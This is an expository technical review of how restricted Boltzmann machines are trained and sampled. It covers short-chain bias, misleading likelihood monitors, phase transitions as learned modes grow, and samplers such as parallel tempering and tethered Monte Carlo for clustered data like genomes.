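A machine with a single mode and Gaussian units makes the effect easy to calculate. Let x be the visible state along the mode and h the hidden state. Given x, the hidden state is Gaussian with mean wx and variance 1, and given h, the visible state is Gaussian with mean wh and variance 1. One sweep therefore multiplies x by w² and adds noise of variance 1 + w². If the chain starts with variance 1, as a random configuration does, its variance after k sweeps is

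V_k = 1 + w² + w⁴ + ... + w^(4k)

For w below 1 the sum approaches 1/(1 − w²), the equilibrium variance. The weight stops changing when V_k equals the variance V of the data, which gives these results:

| Data variance V | k | w² after training | Equilibrium variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.54 | None |
| 10 | 10 | 0.916 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.900 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.14 | None |
| 100 | 100 | 0.992 | 125 |
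| 100 | 1,000 | 0.990 | 100 |

Every machine in the table reproduces the data's variance exactly after k sweeps. When k is too small, the weight has to be too strong because the chain has less time to build up that variance. If V exceeds 2k + 1, w² exceeds 1 and the variance grows without limit. In a machine with ±1 units the variance cannot diverge, but a mode stronger than 1 puts the machine in the ferromagnetic phase. Training with short chains can thus create order that the data do not require, and the machine becomes slower to sample because chains rarely cross between the resulting valleys.

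The example has only one direction, so it cannot show wrong proportions of digits. In a machine with many modes and valleys, all the strengths have to compensate for the short chain at once, and nothing keeps the balance between valleys correct after k sweeps.

### High likelihood without digits

The log-likelihood is the quantity that training is meant to increase, so it seems the natural way to monitor progress. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane compared it with actual samples for three machines trained with k = 10, which differed only in where the chains started:

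| Start of the training chains | Log-likelihood of the data | Samples from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| At the data (contrastive divergence) | High | No recognisable digits in 100,000 sweeps |
| At the previous update's chains | Very high, close to that for k = 10,000 | Digits, but only after very long runs, with too many 0s |
| At random | Very low | All ten digits after 10 sweeps, later too many 1s |

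The machine that generated digits fastest thus had a lower likelihood than one that generated none. Raising k to 100 did not fix contrastive divergence. Chains that started at random almost never reached a digit, while those that started at an image stayed close to it for about 3,000 sweeps and then drifted to configurations that were not digits.

A machine can have a high likelihood and still produce poor samples, because the log-likelihood averages the logarithm of the probability over the data. Suppose a machine describes digits perfectly but assigns them only 2 per cent of its total probability and spreads the other 98 per cent over meaningless images. Each digit then has one fiftieth of its proper probability, which lowers the average log-likelihood by ln 50, or 3.9. In the comparison by Manukian and colleagues, the best persistent chains and the method that beat them differed by 4.0.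 A difference of this size could separate two good machines, or a good machine from one whose equilibrium samples are almost all meaningless.

Wrong proportions lower the log-likelihood even less. If all ten digits are equally common in the data, but 90 per cent of the machine's samples are 1s and the rest are split equally among the other nine digits, the log-likelihood falls by only 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.8.

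The likelihood is also an estimate, which Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane computed by annealed importance sampling with 10,000 to 100,000 intermediate temperatures. If the annealed chains miss a valley, the estimate of the partition function Z comes out too small and the likelihood too high. This error is most likely in a machine with many spurious valleys.

A more useful check compares the average log-probability of the machine's samples with that of the data. The two averages agree when the machine fits the data. In the out-of-equilibrium regime, they crossed at about k sweeps, and the samples' average then kept rising above the data's, because the chains were moving to configurations that the machine made far more probable than real digits. The check does not require Z, because log Z cancels in the difference, but it does require chains that run much longer than k sweeps.

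Reconstruction error, another popular monitor, is the number of pixels that change when a chain starts at an image and runs for one or a few sweeps. Dabelow and Ueda point out that this error falls as successive samples become more alike, so a small value can mean that the chain hardly moves. They recommend reading it as a measure of sampling speed, with larger errors indicating faster sampling.

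### Ageing without a spin glass

Machines trained with a small k relax slowly, in a way that resembles a spin glass. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane started chains at random, ran them for t_w sweeps, and then measured how quickly the chains lost their resemblance to their state at t_w. For the machine trained with k = 10,000, the curves for all waiting times above 500 sweeps coincided, as they must in equilibrium. For the machine trained with k = 10, the relaxation became slower the longer they waited, and it never settled. This behaviour, called ageing, is well known in spin glasses, and Fachechi and colleagues also saw it in their noisy machines.

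Ageing shows that the chain is out of equilibrium but not why. The one-mode machine with w = 1 ages without any disorder. Its variance after t sweeps is 2t + 1, and the correlation between its states at t_w and t_w + t is

√((2t_w + 1) / (2t_w + 2t + 1))

After a wait of 10 sweeps, the correlation falls to 0.31 over the next 100 sweeps, but after a wait of 1,000 it falls only to 0.95. The machine has a single pattern and no frustration, and it ages because its state keeps spreading further from where it started. Ordinary magnets age too. When a ferromagnet cools quickly, regions pointing up and down grow slowly, and larger regions take longer to change.

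The samples from the machines trained from random starts are also evidence against a spin glass. In a spin glass, long chains would freeze in many unrelated arrangements that match no learned pattern. These machines' long chains instead produced mostly 1s, which are among the patterns in the data. This suggests a slow drift towards one learned valley whose probability is far too large. The configurations that appeared after contrastive divergence are better candidates for a glass, since they did not resemble digits. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane did not report the overlaps between samples, which would settle the question.

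### Generating samples and reading the model

Someone who only wants new images can use the out-of-equilibrium regime by training with random starts and a small k, then generating with random starts and the same k. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane found that on MNIST, k = 50 gave samples as good as those of a machine trained with persistent chains and k = 1,000, with a twentieth of the sampling during training. Sample quality at the peak depended little on k and kept improving with further updates even after the likelihood had stopped rising.

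Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues had already used this idea for energy-based models in which a deep convolutional network computes the energy. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), they generated 64×64-pixel faces by running 100 sampling steps from uniform noise. Chains from different starts did not mix, so each stayed near its own mode.

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019), the same group warned against treating such a model as a probability distribution over images. They took networks trained by existing methods and ran the sampler for much longer than in training. In every case the images became unrealistic and their energy fell well below its earlier level. In two dimensions, where they could plot the whole distribution, samples from the short chains matched the target but the energy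 function did not.

The warning matters because many scientists fit RBMs to interpret the weights or to score new configurations. The samples after k sweeps come from a distribution that depends on the random start, k and the weights and has no simple formula, whereas the energy describes the Boltzmann distribution. A biologist who ranks genetic variants by their energy in such a machine is using a distribution that does not match the data, even if the machine generates convincing genomes. The weights are misleading for the same reason. In the one-mode machine with V = 100 and k = 10, the fitted strength is 1.07, above the threshold for ferromagnetic order, while the correct strength is 0.995, below it.

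For these uses, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane recommend keeping k above the mixing time, increasing k during training if necessary. Persistent chains can help. Machines trained with them at k = 100 or more appeared to stay close to equilibrium, although generating a good digit from scratch took at least 10,000 sweeps. The mixing time still needs checking, because persistent chains can fall behind the changing weights.

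### Couplings that grow too strong

In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when a persistent chain falls behind. Their model, also used in the replica theory of scarce data, has one layer of real-valued units with pairwise interactions, or couplings. During training, the data strengthen the coupling matrix along their main directions, the chain's samples weaken it along whatever direction they occupy, and weight decay shrinks it. The chain moves at a rate ν relative to the couplings. The team solved the equations for the couplings and the chain together in the limit of many units.

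The couplings overshoot because the chain's samples cannot counteract their growth along the data's main direction until the chain has aligned with that direction. In the simple case of one training example, no noise in the weights and weight decay of strength γ, the correct leading eigenvalue of the coupling matrix is 1/√γ, but it would approach 1/γ if the samples never counteracted the growth. For γ = 0.4, these values are 1.6 and 2.5.

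Below a critical sampling rate, the chain does not align with the data in the long run, even though the couplings have learned the right direction. Near and below that rate, the leading eigenvalue grows too large and then slowly falls back, and the machine's distribution gets close to the correct one before moving away. Stopping training early helps in this case, but not when sampling is fast.

Tulinski and colleagues checked these predictions in machines small enough for exact calculation. One had 12 binary units, with couplings between all pairs, and was trained on 48 examples with a single persistent chain. With slow sampling, the leading eigenvalue reached 1.670 after 600 updates. The exact value is 1.319, and the fastest sampler, which redrew each unit about ten times per update, gave 1.322.

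They saw the same overshoot in an RBM with 16 visible and 3 hidden units. Much of the damage remained when they replaced the persistent chain with exact samples from the machine's current distribution but drew a new sample only occasionally. Even a perfect sampler therefore gives poor results if training keeps using an old sample while the weights change.

The last test used Potts models, which biologists fit to protein sequences. These are one-layer machines whose units each take one of about twenty values. On artificial proteins of 27 amino acids, with one chain and one attempted change of a single unit per update, the leading eigenvalue reached 19.5 instead of 12.4. The excess disappeared above about three full sweeps per update. Averaging over about 64 chains also removed it, even with short sampling. Standard training uses about 500 chains, and no overshoot was visible at that number.

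The effect was larger for real sequences of the SH3 protein domain, where training with one chain and the shortest sampling made the eigenvalue 3.6 times too large. The couplings still had almost the same set of main directions as in the well-sampled run, so a researcher could trust those directions more than their strengths.

Using many chains worked in these tests, but it does not work for every machine. Averaging over chains reduces random error, but not an error that all the chains share, such as having too many of them in one valley. The 500 chains in the MNIST experiment did not prevent the out-of-equilibrium regime, because they all started at random and ran for too short a time.

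### Do chains freeze as the weights grow?

Another proposed explanation begins with temperature. Because stronger weights act like a lower temperature, a machine whose weights grow during training becomes steadily colder. Süleymanoğlu (2026), in *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models*, argues that this can set off a runaway process:

1. If the inputs to all units grow without limit, each unit's random choice becomes nearly certain, and the fraction of units that change value per sweep falls to zero.
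2. The persistent chains then return the same configurations at every update, so the estimated model average stops changing.
3. If this frozen average differs from the data average, every update adds the same amount to the weights, which grow in proportion to the number of updates.

Each step is conditional. Süleymanoğlu assumes that the inputs grow without limit and acknowledges not deriving this for typical training. Another theorem in the same work shows that any amount of weight decay on the weights and biases keeps the parameters bounded, so the inputs cannot grow without limit at a fixed temperature. Even without weight decay, each update lowers the probability of the configurations that the chains occupy, so continued updates tend to dislodge a stuck persistent chain.

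The fraction of units that change value, which Süleymanoğlu calls the flip rate, is also a poor measure of mixing. A pixel at the edge of a digit image always stays black, but this does not slow the chain. Conversely, in the machine with one hidden unit, 100 visible units and a weight of 0.5, about 39 per cent of the visible units change in every sweep, yet the chain needs 1.4 million sweeps on average to leave its cluster.

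The proposed remedy adjusts the temperature after each pass through the data. Let r be the flip rate and c its running average. The temperature is T = e^λ plus a term proportional to the average difference in free energy between the data and the chains, and the updates are

λ → λ − a(r − c) and c → c + b(r − c)

with small positive constants a and b. The intention is to heat the machine when the flip rate falls below its recent average. But the two updates are proportional to each other, and both λ and c start at zero, so λ always equals −(a/b)c. Since c cannot be negative, e^λ never exceeds its starting value of 1. This part of the rule can cool the machine or undo earlier cooling, but only the free-energy term can raise the temperature above 1.

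Süleymanoğlu tested the rule on MNIST with 512 hidden units, persistent chains with k = 1, weight decay on the weights, 400 passes through the data and seven random starts. The comparison included a constant temperature of 1 and a constant temperature tuned by hand:

| Temperature | Test log-likelihood | Effective number of samples in the estimate of Z | Size of the parameters divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|
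| Constant, 1 | −714 | 65 | 69.0 |
| Constant, tuned | −689 | 66 | 71.7 |
| Regulated | −685 | 311 | 71.5 |

The regulated machines gave steadier estimates of Z, though the number varied between random starts, from 6 to 651 out of 3,900 chains. By the measure in the last column, they also ended slightly colder than the machines at a temperature of 1, so the improvement cannot come from their being warmer at the end of training.

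A more serious problem is that all three sets of machines had lower log-likelihoods than a machine that gives every black-and-white image of 784 pixels the same probability, which scores −784 ln 2, or −543. The machines with 16 hidden units in Manukian and colleagues' comparison reached about −136. The differences between the temperature rules are therefore weak evidence about how to train a machine that fits its data.

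## How valleys appear one after another during training

Short chains and poor settings explain only part of the slowing during training. When the data fall into clusters, a machine that fits them needs separate valleys, and chains rarely cross between them. Bachtis and colleagues found that these valleys form through a series of phase transitions during training, one each time a singular mode passes a critical strength.

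### Two clusters and one hidden unit

The simplest machine studied has N visible units with values ±1, one Gaussian hidden unit with variance 1/N, and no biases. The data form two clusters, one around a pattern ξ with entries ±1 and the other around −ξ. Visible unit i averages mξ_i in the first cluster and −mξ_i in the second, where m is the positive solution of m = tanh(βm) and β > 1 sets how tight the clusters are.

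Given the visible units, the hidden unit has mean (1/N) Σ_j w_j v_j. The data average of v_i h is therefore (1/N) Σ_j w_j ⟨v_i v_j⟩. In these data ⟨v_i v_j⟩ = m² ξ_i ξ_j, so the data average equals m² ξ_i A, where A = (1/N) Σ_j ξ_j w_j measures how well the weights align with the pattern. While the weights are small, the model average is negligible, and

dA/dt = m² A

The alignment grows as exp(m²t), and the components of the weights perpendicular to ξ keep their initial values. The earlier rule for small weights gave a growth rate of V − 1. For clustered data, the variance V along the pattern is about Nm², so the −1 is negligible.

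Soon the aligned part dominates, and the weights are close to wξ_i with a single strength w. Let M be the machine's own magnetisation inside a valley, which satisfies M = tanh(w²M). The gradient then becomes

dw/dt = w (m² − M²)

When w is below 1, the only solution for M is zero, so the mode grows at its full rate. Above 1, M rises and the growth slows. Training stops at w = √β, where M = m and the machine's distribution exactly matches the one that generated the data.

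For N = 900 and β = 1.4, m = 0.81. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, A starts at about 0.0003 and reaches 1 after about 12 units of time.

When the hidden units take values of ±1, the number of them that encode the pattern must be proportional to N, but the mode still grows exponentially. Bachtis and colleagues simulated such machines with 900 visible and 400 to 1,000 hidden units. The mode's growth followed the predicted curve without any adjustment, and the machine magnetised when its singular value crossed 1.

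### Why the distribution splits

Summing over the visible units gives the probability of each hidden value h. It is proportional to exp(−N f(h)), with

f(h) = h²/2 − ln cosh(wh) ≈ (1 − w²)h²/2 + w⁴h⁴/12

Apart from the labels of the visible units, this is the machine for which Roussel and colleagues calculated crossing times. It has two valleys once w exceeds 1. In the expansion, the first term changes sign at w = 1, and the minimum at zero becomes a barrier between two new minima at h = ±√(3(w² − 1))/w². These start at zero and move apart gradually as w grows. Physicists call such a transition continuous, or second-order. In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, the most probable state jumps to a distant one.

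The barrier between the new valleys also starts from zero. Its height per visible unit is approximately

Δf ≈ 3(w² − 1)²/(4w⁴)

By the end of training in the example, Δf is 0.080, so a chain needs on the order of exp(0.080 × 900) ≈ 10^31 sweeps to cross.

This machine has learned its data perfectly. It has no frustration, because relabelling the visible units makes every weight positive. Its magnetisation along the learned pattern is 0.81, so the order is ferromagnetic. Ergodicity breaks because the machine reproduces the two clusters in the data. A better fit cannot remove the barrier between them, because the correct distribution contains it.

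### Later modes split the valleys again

Bachtis and colleagues built four clusters from two patterns with overlap κ and their mirror images. The two patterns agree on a fraction (1 + κ)/2 of the units and disagree on the rest. If η1 is the part they share and η2 is the part in which they differ, the patterns are η1 + η2 and η1 − η2.

The principal components of the data are η1 and η2, not the patterns themselves, so the first modes grow along η1 and η2. Their growth rates are r²(1 + κ)/2 and p²(1 − κ)/2, where r and p are the magnetisations of the data on the two groups of units, with r > p. For κ = 0.5 and β = 2.5, the rates are 0.75 and 0.13, so the second mode takes about six times as long to reach its threshold.

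At the first transition the distribution splits into valleys around η1 and −η1. Three quarters of the units now follow the shared part, and the others still fluctuate freely. At this stage the model captures the two main groups in the data, but not the two clusters within each group. At the second transition the remaining quarter of the units align with η2 or −η2, and each valley splits in two. The final weights match the two original patterns, up to a rotation that leaves the distribution unchanged.

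More patterns lead to more splits, first into coarse groups and then into finer ones. The second split is simple here because η1 and η2 involve different units, so the first mode does not interfere with the second. In general, modes share units and compete for them. The kurtosis condition for combining modes describes this competition.

### Critical slowing down and crossing times

Sampling slows both near each transition and after it, but for different reasons. Near w = 1 the cause is critical slowing down. A sweep multiplies a small magnetisation by about w² on average, so a deviation takes about 1/(1 − w²) sweeps to decay, or 100 sweeps at w² = 0.99. The chain has no barrier to cross, but the pull back towards zero is weak, so it drifts slowly across a wide range of magnetisations.

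Once w exceeds 1, the chain must also cross the barrier. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved how the mixing time changes for the distribution of this machine's visible units, with β = w². Their sampler redraws one randomly chosen unit at a time, so N updates correspond to one sweep:

| Strength w² | Mixing time in sweeps | For N = 900 |
|---|---|---|
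| 0.9 | ln N / (2(1 − w²)) | 34 |
| 1 | Order √N | About 30, up to a constant factor |
| 1.4 | At least exponential in N | About 10^31, from the barrier |
| 1.4, inside one valley | Order ln N | About 7, up to a constant factor |

The last row is for a modified sampler that replaces any configuration with negative magnetisation with its mirror image. A chain confined to one valley then mixes about as quickly as a chain in the paramagnetic phase. Kwon and colleagues found the same sequence of logarithmic, polynomial and exponential mixing times in the one-parameter machine.

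The two effects meet where N × Δf reaches about 1, which happens when w² − 1 is roughly 1/√N. Critical slowing down therefore affects only a narrow range of strengths, and the delay it causes grows only as √N. With 10,000 visible units, the delay is about 100 sweeps, a number that people use in training. Crossing times are a much harder problem because they keep growing for as long as the mode does.

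Bachtis and colleagues emphasise the slowing at the transitions, which they say can be prohibitive for large, clustered datasets. Béreux and colleagues also attribute poor gradient estimates early in training to this slowing. The √N law suggests that the barriers that form after the transitions cause most of the sampling problems, at least when a single mode is involved.

### Tests on real data

To see whether real training passes through such transitions, Bachtis and colleagues trained RBMs with 0/1 units on MNIST, celebrity photographs and human genetic data. A true phase transition gets sharper as the system grows, so they varied the size of the data. They rescaled MNIST to five sizes from 14×14 to 56×56 pixels and the faces to four sizes from 45×45 to 128×128, and shortened the genetic sequences. The hidden layer grew roughly in proportion to the input.

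All these machines used persistent chains with k = 100. To measure a machine's properties during training, Bachtis and colleagues took 1,000 saved copies and ran 1,000 chains through them in order, with 1,000 sweeps on each copy. They then repeated this backwards from the most trained copy, starting every chain in the same cluster. Both directions gave the same results near the transition, which is good evidence that the chains had equilibrated there.

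Their main measurement was the susceptibility χ, defined as N_v times the variance of the magnetisation along a singular mode. It also measures how strongly the machine responds to a small bias along that mode. Theory predicts that near the first transition

χ = 4/(w_c² − w²)

where w_c is the critical strength, which is 4 for 0/1 units without biases. At w = 0 this gives 1/4, the variance of a 0/1 unit that is on half the time. At w = 3.9 it is already 20 times larger. On MNIST the measured curves followed the formula over several powers of ten, with w_c as the only adjustable number.

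The fitted thresholds were 4 for the faces, 4.45 for MNIST and 5.25 for the genetic data. Bachtis and colleagues expected biases to raise the threshold, as they do for random weights, and the size of the shift is plausible. The threshold is one divided by the typical variance of the units, so 5.25 corresponds to a variance of 0.19, the variance of a unit that is on 26 per cent of the time.

In a finite machine χ cannot become infinite, and finite-size scaling describes how its peak depends on size. With N = √(N_v N_h) and β = w²/16, the theory of the one-mode magnet predicts

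χ = √N φ(√N |β − β_c|)

where β_c is the value of β at the threshold and φ is the same function for every size. From the smallest MNIST machine to the largest, N increases 16-fold, so the peak should become four times higher and four times narrower. If one divides χ by √N and plots it against √N |β − β_c|, all the curves should coincide.

They did so near the transition, most closely for the largest machines, and the same scaling worked for the faces and the genetic data. Bachtis and colleagues concluded that the first transition belongs to the same class as the mean-field paramagnetic-to-ferromagnetic one, in which every unit effectively interacts with every other. They took the exponents from theory instead of fitting them, so the agreement does not exclude slightly different values. The images at the two largest MNIST sizes are enlargements of the 28×28 originals and contain no new detail,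 but this matters little for the first mode because the transition sharpens with the number of units that align together.

The chains' relaxation time also grew near the threshold, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, each of the first ten modes showed a peak in χ when its strength came close to 4. The scaling test covered only the first transition, so the evidence for the later modes is only that the curves look alike.

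Bachtis and colleagues used a hysteresis experiment to test directly whether the distribution had split. They added a bias along the first learned pattern to machines trained on 128×128 images of faces. They raised the bias in small steps, lowered it to the opposite value and returned it to zero, continuing the same chains throughout. Beyond the transition, the magnetisation lagged behind the bias and traced a loop, because the chains stayed in a valley that the bias no longer favoured. Spin glasses can also show hysteresis, but here the two valleys lie along a learned pattern.

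Béreux and colleagues, however, write that on the full MNIST set and on faces, learning the first modes does not split the distribution into two isolated valleys. Their face images had 32×32 pixels, one sixteenth as many as in the hysteresis experiment. Barriers grow with the size of the machine, so the smaller images may explain the difference. Their result also shows that a mode can pass its threshold without creating valleys that trap chains in practice.

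The transitions do not depend on good sampling. When Bachtis and colleagues trained on MNIST with contrastive divergence or with chains started at random, both with k = 10, the peaks were often weaker and the timing changed, but the sequence of transitions remained. *Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs* (2025) maps the machine to a diffusion process and describes the same splitting of the free energy during training, with the variable tied to the largest singular value distinguishing the two sides. Whether many more hidden units would hinder the splitting is an open question.

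### Persistent chains after a split

Persistent chains are well suited to a continuous transition because the new valleys open where the chains already are, and the chains follow them as they separate. If the chains are in equilibrium when the valleys open, each valley receives the correct share of chains.

The shares then become fixed almost immediately. In the example with 900 visible units, the expected wait for a crossing reaches 10,000 sweeps when w is only about 6 per cent above its threshold. Training covers this distance in about one per cent of the time it took to reach the threshold. If the proportions later need to change, because a bias changes or another mode alters the relative depth of two valleys, the chains cannot redistribute.

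Suppose the machine has reached w = √1.4 with its chains split evenly between the valleys, but 90 per cent of the data belong to the upper cluster. A bias of ln 9/(2Nm), or 0.0015, on each visible unit along the pattern would correct the proportions. Such a small bias does not move the chains between valleys, so the estimated gradient keeps raising it. Béreux and colleagues report that a system in a valley disfavoured by a bias stays there until the valley disappears. In this machine, the valley disappears at a bias of about 0.15, a hundred times the correct value.

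Long before the bias nears 0.15, the machine's true distribution has almost no probability left in the lower valley, but half the chains are still there. Estimates from the chains are therefore badly wrong, even though the machine was nearly correct at the start. As the bias approaches 0.15, the chains leave the lower valley almost together, the estimated average jumps from too low to too high, and the updates reverse. A smaller learning rate slows this down, but the bias still overshoots because the crossing time is extremely long at any learning rate.

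Béreux and colleagues report that persistent chains often fail in this way on clustered data. The chains' statistics quickly move away from equilibrium, and the machine gets worse.

### Valleys as stored knowledge

Ergodicity breaking hinders sampling, but He and Lubchenko (2024) argue in *Knowledge as a Breaking of Ergodicity* that it can also be seen as the way a model stores what it has learned. They start from a model of N binary units whose energy contains every possible product of units. This model requires 2^N parameters and can reproduce any dataset exactly. Practical models keep only a few of these terms, and He and Lubchenko argue that omitting the rest creates several competing minima in both parameter space and configuration space.

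One example is an inverter gate, a pair of units that should always have opposite values. The full model needs one connection between the units. Without it, the model has only the two biases, and training has two equally good solutions. One makes "up, down" the most probable of the four states and "down, up" the least probable, although both are correct. The other does the reverse. Averaging the two solutions gives zero biases, which make all four states equally probable, as they would be in an untrained model with no biases.

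Configurations that never occur in the data are so numerous that together they would outweigh the data unless each had a much higher energy. For 784 binary pixels, the gap must be close to 784 ln 2, or about 543 in units of the temperature. He and Lubchenko compare the data and the meaningless configurations to two phases of matter, like a solid and its melt. In this picture, a trained model is a set of free-energy minima, each centred on patterns from the data. The barrier between these minima and the meaningless configurations is useful because it stops the model from drifting into meaningless output, but the barriers between the minima themselves slow down both training and retrieval.

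Missing terms do not explain the valleys that Bachtis and colleagues found. At the end of training, their machine with one hidden unit reproduces the data distribution exactly, so it omits nothing, yet ergodicity still breaks because the barrier comes from the data. The inverter gate has only two units, so it has no real barrier, and its two minima come from forcing the units to be independent. He and Lubchenko suggest that broken ergodicity marks RBMs as reduced models, but a complete model of clustered data would also trap its sampling chains.

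Their account does agree with the solvable machine on the main point, that trapping can result from successful learning. In that case, removing the valleys cannot be the remedy. He and Lubchenko propose a separate model for each minimum, so that no chain ever needs to cross a barrier. One could then set the proportions by counting the data in each cluster, which would avoid the runaway bias. But each model must learn from its own share of the data, including any features that the clusters have in common. The number of models could also become very large, since K active modes without biases already give 2^K valleys.

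### What the theory leaves out

The calculation assumes exact averages, unlimited data and a small, fixed number of patterns. The analysis by Xu and colleagues does not assume unlimited data, but it also covers only machines with a few hidden units.

The transitions are clearly separated only when the principal components have very different variances, because the variances determine how fast the modes grow. In real data, many of the smaller components have similar variances, so their modes should reach the threshold at about the same time and their transitions should overlap.

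The weights also do not stay aligned with the principal components. In the genetic data, the first two singular vectors matched the first two components for a while, then moved away as the machine learned better ways to encode the data. Bachtis and colleagues call this a limitation of current theory. The solvable machines with several modes also have Gaussian hidden units, which cannot capture the more complex dependencies that binary units can.

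The largest gap in this explanation is late training, when dozens of modes are active and share the same units. The argument that each mode splits existing valleys along its own direction no longer applies then, and the random parts of many modes could add up to disorder, as crosstalk between stored patterns does in a Hopfield network. The cascade explains why a machine has valleys early in training without a spin glass, but it does not rule out one forming later.

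## Sampling a machine trained on clustered data

A machine that fits clustered data must have barriers between its valleys, so the sampler has to get past them. Researchers have developed several samplers to do this since 2010, and human genome data have become a common test for them.

### Why genomes are harder than digits

These tests use the genetic data on which Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane saw the mixing time rise abruptly. The 5,008 DNA sequences come from 2,504 people in 26 populations, and each variable records whether a sequence differs from a reference genome at one position. Projected onto their second and third principal components, the sequences form four groups with clear gaps between them. In *Learning a Restricted Boltzmann Machine using biased Monte Carlo sampling*, Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2022) trained an RBM on these data for only 1,000 updates and then ran Gibbs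 chains for 100,000 sweeps, but no chain crossed the widest gap. In their 2024 work on fast training, Béreux and colleagues estimated that Gibbs sampling needs one million to ten million sweeps on RBMs trained on genome data.

Handwritten digits also form clusters, but the ten classes overlap. A chain can turn a 0 into a 1 by way of other digits, and the relaxation time of a well-trained machine on the full MNIST set was only about 1,000 sweeps. A machine trained only on 0s and 1s lacks that route. In the 2022 experiments, the relaxation time of such a machine exceeded 10 million sweeps once it had learned its first mode. After about 100 updates, the relaxation time became measurable because later modes opened routes around the barrier between the two digits. The genome machines showed no comparable drop in relaxation time.

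### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering lets a trapped configuration escape through hotter copies of the machine, as it does in simulations of machines with random weights. Desjardins, Courville and colleagues (2010), in *Tempered Markov Chain Monte Carlo for training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used it to estimate the model average during training. On a toy dataset it improved both the samples and the likelihood.

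In the machine with one hidden unit, 100 visible units and a weight of 0.5, the average wait for a change of cluster is 1.4 million sweeps. Heating the machine to T = 5, which is equivalent to reducing the weight to 0.1, cuts the wait to 4.4 sweeps. With five copies at weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, about half of the attempted exchanges between neighbours are accepted. A configuration then moves to the hottest copy and back in roughly 100 sweeps, which takes about 500 sweeps of computation across the five copies.

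Each copy adds computation, and the method needs more copies as the barriers grow during training. *Adaptive Parallel Tempering for Stochastic Maximum Likelihood Learning of RBMs* (2010) therefore adds copies as training proceeds, which keeps the chains moving without running a long ladder of temperatures from the start.

### Where heating fails

The example works because its two clusters are mirror images, which keep equal probabilities at every temperature. Clusters in real data differ in size and variety. Consider a machine with one hidden unit and 800 visible units, whose biases make the two states of the hidden unit equally likely at T = 1. In the first state each visible unit takes its preferred value 95 per cent of the time, which gives a tight cluster. In the second state it does so 80 per cent of the time, which gives a loose one. The loose cluster contains far more configurations,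 each of them less probable, and heating favours whichever cluster has more configurations:

| Temperature | Share of the tight cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92% |
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.01 | 8% |
| 1.02 | 0.9% |
| 1.05 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1.10 | 1 in 2 billion |

Like the melting of ice, this transition is discontinuous, and the temperature range over which it happens shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of units.

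Such a transition makes the temperature ladder ineffective. If the copy at T = 1 is in the tight cluster and the copy at T = 1.05 is in the loose one, the exchange rule accepts a swap between them about once in 90,000 attempts. Adding temperatures in between does not help, because a configuration that changes valley in a hot copy still has to come down through T = 1.10 and T = 1.05, where the tight cluster has almost no probability. Nearly every configuration that comes down therefore arrives in the loose cluster, and the copy at T = 1 almost never receives a new configuration from the tight one.

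Béreux and colleagues gave this explanation in 2024 for the poor performance of temperature ladders on trained RBMs, but the ladders can also fail in other ways. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Roussel and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Sampling with Stacked Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained a machine on configurations of a two-dimensional magnet, whose two valleys are mirror images. Parallel tempering still never reversed the magnetisation. They point out that the method needs very many temperatures near a critical point, and that the extra computation can outweigh the gain.

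### Tethered Monte Carlo

If the direction that separates the clusters is known, one can force the chain through the improbable region between them. Tethered Monte Carlo does this by attaching the magnetisation to a spring. For RBMs, Béreux and colleagues proposed in 2022 to measure the magnetisation m along the leading principal components of the data, since these are the first directions that the machine learns. With one direction, the algorithm has five steps:

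1. Choose a grid of target values t that covers the range of m in the data, with a margin at each end.
2. For each target, run a separate simulation with the energy E(v, h) + (α/2)(m − t)², where α is the stiffness of the spring.
3. Record the average of t − m, the amount by which the machine has pulled the spring away from its target.
4. Add up these averages along the grid to obtain a potential Ω(t). The probability of each target is proportional to exp(−αΩ(t)).
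5. To obtain any average over the original machine, compute it at each target and weight the results by these probabilities.

Step 4 works because the derivative of the logarithm of the constrained partition function with respect to t is −α times the average of t − m. The only errors in step 5's correction for the spring come from the grid spacing and the noise in the averages.

The spring removes the barrier if it is stiff enough. In the two-cluster machine with 900 visible units and a mode of strength √1.4, the free energy curves downwards at m = 0 with a curvature of 900 × 0.4 = 360. A spring with α = 10,000, a typical value in the 2022 experiments, is much stiffer than this, so the constrained machine has a single valley at every target. At a target of 0.4, the magnetisation settles about 0.012 above the target because the free energy slopes down towards the valley at 0.81. Integrating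 these displacements over targets from 0 to 0.81 and multiplying by α gives the barrier of 72 that an ordinary chain would have to cross.

In a machine fitted to artificial data with five clusters in 1,000 dimensions, ordinary chains were still in a single cluster after 100,000 sweeps. Tethered sampling with 250 targets found all five in the right proportions using runs of 30 sweeps. For a machine trained on the MNIST 0s and 1s, tethered chains relaxed in under 15 sweeps while only one mode was active.

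### What tethering showed about persistent chains

Tethering measures a machine's true distribution, so it can also show how far training with ordinary chains has gone wrong. Béreux and colleagues trained a machine on two clusters in 1,000 dimensions, using persistent chains with ten sweeps per update. Up to update 91, each chain changed cluster several times in 5,000 sweeps, and the persistent chains matched the true distribution. By update 96, chains rarely changed cluster. From then on, the share of chains in each cluster stayed fixed while the machine's true distribution drifted, until almost all of its probability lay in one cluster.

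The persistent chains still showed two clusters, so a researcher who looked only at them would have seen nothing wrong. The problem was visible in the strength of the first mode, which kept growing in this machine but settled at a constant value in one trained with tethered averages. The tethered machine reproduced both clusters in the right proportions, even though its learning rate was a hundred times higher.

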